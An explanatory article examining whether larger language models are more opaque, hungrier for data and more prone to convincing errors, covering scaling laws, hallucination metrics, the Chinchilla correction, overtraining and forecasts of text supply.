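# Larger language models and the concern about opacity, data demand and convincing errors

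## What is the concern, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers have made them thousands of times larger since the late 2010s, and critics have objected for almost as long. These critics usually complain that a larger model is harder to understand, needs more text to learn from, and produces more false statements that sound right. These are three separate claims, and any of them could be true while the other two are false, though people tend to accept or reject them together.

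### How developers build a language model

The program is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units, with each layer passing its results to the next. Every connection between units has a numerical strength. These numbers are the model's parameters, often called weights, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them.

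Most companies describe their training only in outline, so an open project is a better example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fully describes a model with 32 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built and published. The team first assembled a pool of about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and drew from it a training mix of roughly 6 trillion. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word.

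Pre-training comes next and takes most of the time. The network receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The software then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. The Olmo team did this over 5.5 trillion tokens, for nine and a half days on 512 specialised chips and another 35 days on 1,024. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence in the training data shapes the network just as a true one does.

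This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training makes it usable. The Olmo team trained its base model first on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the result and reward a correct one. Post-training took about nine days, compared with about 47 for everything before it. At two dollars per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million, excluding the research behind the training method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, estimates that developing a leading commercial system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

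One version of Olmo 3 also learned to write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that some models produce before an answer. Such models do better on hard problems partly because they use more computation on each one, without any added parameters. "Scaling" can refer to parameters, training tokens or training compute (the total number of calculations, which grows with both), and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

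### Where the concern comes from

The oldest text behind the concern, Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), predates chatbots. It lists ten limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote mostly about image recognition, game playing and early question-answering systems. The first limit he lists is the need for large amounts of data. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can work out at once who has one. The networks of the time had no mechanism for learning from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. A chatbot can now use a definition typed into the prompt, but only after training on trillions of tokens, far more text than any person reads.

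Marcus also complained that deep networks were not transparent enough. Programmers ordinarily name a variable for what it does, but developers of a neural network can identify a parameter only by its unit and layer. He left open how much this mattered, since it might not matter in a robust system that works alone but could matter a great deal for debugging or medical diagnosis. He was firmer in doubting that networks could be trusted, because they did well on most of a domain and then failed on small changes. For example, when the researchers Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted a distracting sentence into reading-comprehension passages, mean accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

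Size plays little part in any of this. Marcus came closest to addressing it in a 1997 experiment, in which he trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers. They failed on odd numbers, and adding more units or layers did not help. So he claimed that making networks larger would not solve the problem, which is a weaker claim than saying it would make the problem worse.

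Three years later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked directly, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whether language models could be too big. Among the models they listed, Google's BERT had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion and 570 gigabytes, and Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion and 745 gigabytes. Parameters and training text both grew in those years, but not in proportion. From BERT to Switch-C, parameters rose about 4,600-fold and text only about 47-fold. RoBERTa was hardly larger than BERT but used ten times as much text.

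Bender and colleagues worried less about the quantity of data than about nobody knowing what it contained. They called this problem "documentation debt". A developer who scrapes text from the web without recording what is in it soon has a collection too large for anyone to document afterwards. They proposed budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget would cover.

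The paper's famous phrase, "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by probability), comes from a different argument. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model learns from the form of language, has no access to meaning, and strings together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine. People who read a fluent paragraph automatically imagine someone who means something by it, so they find sense and intention there. As an illustration, the paper reprints GPT-3's answer to a question about the leader of Russia's Wagner mercenary group, a confident biography full of dates, postings and commands. Readers can't tell from the prose which of those details are right.

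Whether a model understands anything does not determine how often it is wrong. A system without understanding could be right nearly always, and people are often wrong despite understanding. The argument does support the prediction that as text gets more fluent, readers will lose the clumsy phrasing that used to warn them of errors. Bender and colleagues cited a machine translation case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. That was a short phrase and no large language model was to blame, so they were forecasting when they extended the concern to longer, more fluent text.

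In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, put the concern in political terms. In a statement on large-scale AI models, it used the phrase "pathologies of scale" and argued that only a handful of firms could afford the computing power and data, and that those firms were disclosing less. It cited an estimate that the computing needed to train PaLM, a Google model, cost $20 million. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. AI Now wanted regulators to demand documentation from developers. This secrecy is only loosely linked to model size. Expense does narrow the field to rich companies, but OpenAI chose to withhold those details, and a company can keep a small model just as secret.

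### Three claims and a premise

The clearest evidence for testing the concern comes from a family of models that one team trained at several sizes on the same text and in the same way. Comparing last year's chatbot with this year's doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the developer has usually also changed the data, the post-training and the product.

The opacity claim holds that larger models are harder to understand. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep their systems secret. Most people cannot read code. And a machine-learning system that weighs a vast number of variables at once does not work in steps that a human mind can follow, even when an expert can see the whole system. Inability to read code does not change with the size of a model, so only the other two matter here. Technical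 opacity is the difficulty of explaining why a network gave an output, even with full access to it. Institutional opacity is what outsiders cannot know because the developer does not disclose it.

Olmo 3 shows that a model can have one kind of opacity without the other. The Olmo team released its data, code, training logs and intermediate versions, so there is almost no institutional opacity, but the model's 32 billion parameters are still just numbers that people can't readily interpret. Outsiders face both kinds with GPT-4. Documentation debt doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because a developer can publish every file and still not know what most of them contain.

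If technical opacity grows with size, then methods for explaining a network's behaviour should explain less of it as the models in a family get larger, even when researchers have full access to every model. If the methods work as well or better on larger models, that is evidence against the claim. The test for institutional opacity is whether disclosure varies with model size at all, after accounting for who the developer is and what it sells.

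The weak version of the data claim is that a larger model needs more training text to make good use of its parameters. The strong version is that this need will exceed the supply of text. Training runs in which the best amount of text rises with the parameter count would support the weak version. The strong version also needs an estimate of how much usable text exists. Methods that get the same performance from less text count against both versions, and such methods exist to some degree. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size with about one sixth of the training tokens. However, small models can also need a lot of data. Bender and colleagues noted that compressed versions of BERT, some with a fifth of its parameters, still relied on large quantities of data.

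The claim about convincing errors concerns both how many false statements models make and how readily readers believe them. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. Inverse scaling on factual questions would be strong evidence for the critics, and a steady fall in wrong answers as models grow would be strong evidence against them. Testing how readily readers believe the errors requires experiments that show people false statements from smaller and larger models and record how many they believe. The two results could easily point in opposite directions, because a larger model might make half as many errors but each might be twice as hard to spot.

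All three claims rest on the premise that the field advances mainly by making models larger. Bender and colleagues called size the "primary driver" of better performance, which was a fair description in 2021. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also attributes earlier gains largely to larger models and to more data and computing power in initial training. But it finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Rising parameter counts at the leading laboratories, followed by performance gains, would support the premise, while large gains at constant size would weaken it. If the premise is false, the claims may still be true of large models, but they would be much less useful for predicting what the next generation will be like.

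### Accuracy, abstention and hallucination

Much of the disagreement over whether models hallucinate more or less than they used to comes from dividing the number of hallucinations by different totals. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in the sources cited for it. Hallucinations are hard to count in a long answer, which may contain twenty claims, so many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) ask for short facts. The model can then be right, be wrong, or abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

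*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a benchmark of this kind, with 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its main index rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including abstentions. A sample prompt in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

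Two imaginary models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right, gets 36 wrong, and abstains on 4. Model B gets 30 right, gets 14 wrong, and abstains on 56.

| Measure | How to compute it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 30% |
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 4% | 56% |
| Net score | right − wrong | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong, of all questions | wrong ÷ all questions | 36% | 14% |
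| Wrong, of questions attempted | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 37.5% | 31.8% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 90% | 20% |

Model A is twice as accurate as model B, but it also hallucinates more because it almost always guesses when it lacks the answer. How much more depends on the denominator. In the last row, A's rate is four and a half times B's, but as a share of attempted questions the two rates are nearly equal. Any of the bottom three rows could be called the "hallucination rate", so a headline writer who omits the denominator could pick whichever figure suits the story.

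The net score assumes that one wrong answer cancels exactly one right answer. If a wrong answer instead cancels k right answers, A scores 60 − 36k and B scores 30 − 14k, and the two are equal when k is about 1.36. A is the better model when k is lower than that, as in a pub quiz. For drug doses, where an error may easily do twice as much harm as a correct answer does good, B is better, with a score of 2 against −12 for A.

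Real models show the same pattern. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models can say about people, places and other entities, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave descriptions that matched the reference in 38.80% of cases. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of all questions and abstained on about 31%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.67% and abstained on under 3%. As a share of the questions each model failed to get right, which is the measure *AA-Omniscience* uses, the hallucination rates are 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions in *KGHaluBench*, and a model that declines that often is not much use.

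A low hallucination rate also does not show whether a model abstained on the right questions. If model B would have got 40 of its 56 unanswered questions right, abstaining lowered its net score by 24 points. If it would have got only 5 right, abstaining raised its net score by 46 points. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

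## Are leading models still growing, and why does growth take more data?

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is a dense model, meaning that it uses all 175 billion of its parameters to process every token. The large open-weight models of 2026 (those whose parameters anyone can download) instead use a design called mixture of experts. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The size of these models is therefore described by two numbers, the total parameters and the parameters active for each token. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a model with 744 billion total parameters and 40 billion active ones. It has 256 experts, and each token is processed by eight of them plus one that is always on.

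Whether leading models are still growing depends on the measure. Since 2020, total parameters, active parameters, training tokens, training compute and the compute used to answer queries have changed separately.

### The size record from GPT-3 to 2026

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running one token through a network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. For a mixture of experts, N counts only the active parameters.

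*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the parameter and token counts of the early models below. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives the figures for its models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the others.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Tokens per active parameter |
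|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 670 |
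| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 |

From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, total parameters rose about ninefold, training compute about 30-fold and training tokens 110-fold, while active parameters fell by 72%. The ninefold rise depends on starting from GPT-3, because Google's Switch-C, a mixture-of-experts model that Bender and colleagues listed in 2021, already had 1.57 trillion parameters, almost exactly as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

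Within a single developer's line, though, models are getting bigger again. *Bigger models are not the way*, a blog post by arrowtsx (2026), lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 at 355 billion parameters, GLM-5 at 744 billion and GLM-5.2 at 753 billion. Mistral went from 675 billion in Mistral Large 3 (Mistral, 2025) to 1.05 trillion in Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, 2026). Active parameters grew by only about a quarter in each case, from 32 to 40 billion between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and from 41 to 52 billion at Mistral. Developers are adding capacity to store what the model learns while limiting the computation needed for each token.

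DeepSeek's latest model goes against even that. The company says that the base version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matches that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in world knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total parameters. That count excludes the 196 billion parameters of the lookup memory, which would raise the fraction to nearly a half. DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, and it concedes that the smaller model trails very large models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

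The compute spent on an answer depends on the number of tokens generated as well as the size of the model. By the two-operations rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs less than a third as much work per token as GPT-3 did, leaving aside the extra work that long documents require, but it writes far more tokens. When arrowtsx gave it a flawed programming question, it produced about 7,700 tokens of reasoning, which took roughly four times the computation of a 500-token reply from GPT-3. GLM-5.2 used about 800 tokens on the same question. Extra reasoning can also make up for smaller size on some tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the Flash model, with 13 billion active parameters, does about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget, but scores lower on knowledge tests.

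All these figures come from companies that publish their models. DeepSeek put V4-Pro three to six months behind the best closed systems, so open models are a fair guide to the trend in size, but they don't show how big the leading models are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders look for clues such as prices. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, noted that OpenAI charged $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output for GPT-4.5, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, and thought the difference probably reflected size. This is weak evidence, because prices also include margins and guesses about demand. arrowtsx assumes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have one to two trillion parameters, and concludes from the small gap between them and GLM-5.2 that intelligence has plateaued. That conclusion depends on a guess about the size of the closed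 models.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the turn to post-training

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 did not follow this pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out earlier the same year. OpenAI published neither figure. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ operations if it had kept to the old pattern.

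Epoch AI attributed the drop to larger gains from extra post-training compute. Most language models had used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to train models to reason, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch roughly estimated that the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get equal results with $20 million and $2 million.

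According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it didn't have time to run the extra experiments and collect the extra high-quality post-training data that this would have needed. It was under pressure to release a model soon because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for a model called GPT-5.

Larger pre-training runs also still improved models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a curve to eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. He used it to predict how well a model trained with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute should score. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the curve. The large investment brought a normal improvement, but a cheaper way to improve models had just appeared.

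The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thought the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments, rather than final training runs or answering users, took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Epoch also expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-4.5. It expected post-training to grow so fast that it would soon cost about as much as pre-training, after which further growth would require larger budgets.

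The complaints about opacity, data demand and convincing errors assume that leading models keep growing, which is only partly true. More compute kept producing better models, but for at least a year adding parameters was not the best way to improve them. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year.

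### Getting more from each parameter

A model can also improve without growing. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how fast this happens. They trained small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, with one fixed recipe and used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with size. This let them estimate how many parameters a model trained with that recipe would need to match any other model's score. They defined the other model's capability density as that number divided by its actual parameter count. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model would has a density of 3.

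Across 29 open base models and five benchmarks, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM, released in February 2024, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released in September 2023. Xiao and colleagues warned that the rate depends on the reference models and on the benchmarks, which in their study test exam knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming.

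Unlike reasoning, factual recall does not seem to have improved much among models of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a test of factual recall on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Models with ten times the parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. If models had become more efficient at storing facts as quickly as they did at reasoning, scores at a given size should also have risen by about 15 points per year. They rose by about 1.6 points per year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this evidence, a developer who wants a model to remember more facts still has to make it bigger.

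DeepSeek's two reports give conflicting evidence on the finding. The knowledge gap between V4-Flash and V4-Pro, which the company attributes to Flash's smaller parameter count, fits it well. The claim that V4.1-Flash matches V4-Pro in world knowledge conflicts with it, unless the lookup memory or the extra 12 trillion training tokens made up the difference. An independent test of V4.1-Flash would be stronger evidence than either company table.

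If the link between model size and factual knowledge holds, researchers can also use it to estimate the size of closed models from their factual scores, which is the main purpose of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. These estimates assume that closed models store facts no more efficiently than open ones, which nobody outside the closed laboratories can check.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens before an expensive run begins, using formulas called scaling laws. These formulas predict the loss, which is the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability the network gives the correct next token. A loss of 2.0 means p is typically about 13.5%.

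Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell smoothly, by about 5% with each doubling of the parameters as long as there was enough text. They concluded that most of any increase in compute should go to larger models, with the best model size growing as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be 29 times larger and trained on 3.5 times as much text.

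Hoffmann and colleagues listed GPT-3, Jurassic, Gopher and MT-NLG. These models ranged from 175 billion parameters to MT-NLG's 530 billion, but were all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each, giving smaller models more tokens so that all the models in a budget used the same amount of compute. Within each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. As the budget grew, the best size and the best number of tokens rose at nearly the same rate.

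The earlier group, Kaplan and colleagues, reached a different result partly because of when they measured some of their models. During training, the software adjusts the parameters by smaller and smaller amounts on a set schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and took some measurements partway through, when the adjustments were still large. A model performs worse at that point than it would at the end of a shorter schedule, and these measurements helped to bias the result towards larger models. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

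DeepMind then tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on over four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. The comparison covered only one pair of models, and Hoffmann and colleagues noted that a larger training set is also more likely to contain some of the test material.

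To summarise all their runs, they fitted this formula:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on too little text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

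By these numbers, GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size. Its shortage of parameters added 0.06 to the loss, while its shortage of text added 0.25. Doubling the parameters would have lowered the loss by about 0.013, while doubling the text would have lowered it by about 0.044 for the same amount of compute.

Growth takes more data because adding parameters shrinks only the parameter term, and eventually the text term is nearly all that is left to improve. For a fixed compute budget, the split between parameters (N) and tokens (D) is best when moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. If α and β are about equal, both N and D should grow with the square root of the compute. A budget 100 times larger then calls for 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion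 tokens would become 700 billion and 14 trillion, and the training compute, estimated as 6ND, would rise from 5.9 × 10²³ to 5.9 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

The best way to split extra compute between parameters and training tokens is not known exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the optimal number of parameters grows with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.46, 100 times the compute would mean about 8 times the parameters and 12 times the tokens. All three estimates imply that larger models need much more text. They projected that a dense model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion on about 216 trillion, but warned that projections this far out are uncertain. How much of a problem this is depends on how much usable text exists.

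The claim that larger models need more text doesn't depend on Chinchilla, because Kaplan and colleagues' rule also required more text for larger models. The dispute was over whether they need a little more or a lot more.

### Larger models learn more from each token

The same formula gives a seemingly opposite answer. Suppose two developers both want a loss of 2.0, one with a 70-billion-parameter model and the other with a 7-billion-parameter model. How much text does each need?

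With the published constants, the parameter term is 0.083 for the large model. Subtracting that and E from 2.0 leaves 0.227 for the text term, which takes about 0.43 trillion tokens to reach. For the small model, the parameter term is 0.183. That leaves 0.127 for the text term, which takes about 3.4 trillion tokens. The small model needs nearly eight times as much text to do equally well.

Kaplan and colleagues had seen this directly in their training runs, where larger networks reached the same loss in fewer steps and with fewer examples. Researchers call this sample efficiency. So larger models don't need more data to reach the same performance, but a developer who pays for a larger model should also buy more text, because otherwise much of the money is wasted.

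However, the constants in that calculation turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, couldn't get the original data, so they extracted it from a published graph, reading each dot's position for size and compute and its colour for loss. The published formula did not fit the 240 usable points they recovered. It also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla and their other two methods agreed with 20. The reported uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

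The DeepMind team confirmed the cause. Their fitting software had averaged the errors where it should have added them up, and the resulting numbers were so small that it stopped searching too early. On top of that, the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the text term by about 13% for a typical run. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version is:

L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

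This puts the best ratio back at around 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice survived the error in the formula. The comparison between large and small models changes a good deal more:

| Target loss | Constants | Tokens for 70 billion parameters | Tokens for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2022, as published | 0.43 trillion | 3.4 trillion |
| 2.0 | 2024 correction | 0.62 trillion | about 100,000 trillion |
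| 2.1 | 2022, as published | 0.12 trillion | 0.43 trillion |
| 2.1 | 2024 correction | 0.095 trillion | 0.62 trillion |

With the corrected constants, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text would level off at a loss of 1.9987, so reaching 2.0 would take far more text than anyone could collect. That result is fragile because the standard error on the first constant alone is 0.03, more than twenty times the gap between 1.9987 and 2.0. A slightly different fit could make 2.0 easy or impossible to reach. The estimate is steadier at a loss of 2.1, where the correction increases the larger model's advantage. The small model then needs six and a half times as much text as the larger one, instead of about three and a half times.

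The formula is an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) tested a modified version that lets the two shortages interact, as Kaplan's did, and that usually predicted unseen training runs better. In the furthest extrapolations, the error fell from 9.82 to 1.57 in one test but only from 2.46 to 2.32 in another. Besiroglu and colleagues cite several groups that confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. One of those groups also found that higher-quality text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

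### Why developers train small models far past the optimum

Almost no developers still follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had about 170, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had some 2,800 per active parameter. The textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule only minimises loss for a given training budget. If that were a developer's only goal, such high ratios would be a mistake. But people also have to run the model after training, perhaps billions of times, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter.

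With the corrected constants, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, should reach a loss of about 1.97. A model half its size can match that if it trains on 3.65 trillion tokens, which takes 30% more training compute. Once trained, the smaller model uses half as much compute per token. Its total compute, including training, falls below Chinchilla's after users have put about 2.5 trillion tokens through it, or a billion requests of 2,500 tokens each.

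In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) built the cost of use properly into the scaling formula and reached a similar conclusion. A developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule advises. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving with more text, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios, so the half-size model above would probably need somewhat more than 3.65 trillion tokens.

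Overtraining also accounts for part of the densing law. Xiao and colleagues define a model's density by comparing it with a reference model trained on one trillion tokens, so a developer can raise the density by training on more text. On the corrected Chinchilla constants, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens performs like a 19-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion, so its density would be 2.7 without any improvement in method.

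There is no settled way to judge how much data a mixture-of-experts model should train on, because the Chinchilla experiments used dense models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 670 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter, so it looks extremely overtrained by the first count and almost exactly optimal by the second. A commenter in the forum thread *How to update if pre-training is dead* suggests that about 240 tokens per active parameter might be best for a model that uses one parameter in 32, which is close to V4-Pro's proportion. That would put V4-Pro at not quite three times the optimum. This estimate is rough, but it fits the economic argument for overtraining, since DeepSeek serves its models to many people and wants each token to be cheap.

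The link critics draw between model size and data is therefore weaker than it was in 2022. A larger budget still calls for more text, and larger models still get more out of each token. But the developers in the table who used the most text per active parameter did so with their smaller models, to make them cheap to run. Capping parameter counts would not by itself stop demand for text from growing, and could increase it, because a developer who can't add parameters has to get the same improvement from more tokens.

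## Is there enough data for larger models?

Children learn their first language from fewer than 100 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, and recent models use far more than that. The table below includes the models already described and adds figures from *Kimi K2* (2025), *Motif 3* (2026), the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) and Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The last column assumes 0.8 words per token, the average for English given in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022).

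| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.3 trillion | 2,400 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 11,000 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 124,000 |
| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 trillion | 100,000 |
| Solar Open (2026) | 19.7 trillion | 158,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 25 trillion | 200,000 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 28.5 trillion | 228,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 264,000 |
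| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 45 trillion | 360,000 |

The multiples are rough, because much of the training data is code or text in other languages, and some of it is repeated or written by other models. They also don't always increase with model size. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in total and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, while Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion and trained on 25 trillion.

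The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million, and entrants compete on tests of syntax, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The first edition drew more than 30 entries. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winners, built on a network design called LTG-BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. For the second edition, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, let entrants assemble their own datasets within the same limits.

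So a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn grammar. But 100 million words is about a thousand long books, too few to contain most of the facts, program code and mathematics that people ask chatbots about.

### How much human text there is

Villalobos and colleagues have twice forecast when developers will run out of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2022 forecast had high-quality English text running out by 2024. That did not happen, partly because the forecast defined high-quality text too narrowly. Other researchers found in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than human-curated collections, which made much more text usable.

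The 2024 revision therefore starts from the whole indexed web, the pages that a search engine can find. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Accounting for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting performance much, which would leave about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They then multiplied the total by up to five because developers can train on the same text repeatedly.

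The demand estimate is the average of two projections. One continues the historical trend, in which training sets grew about 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from a forecast of training compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Demand meets supply at about 400 trillion tokens, most likely in 2028 and probably between 2026 and 2032. If developers train smaller models on extra text, as most now do, this happens about a year earlier.

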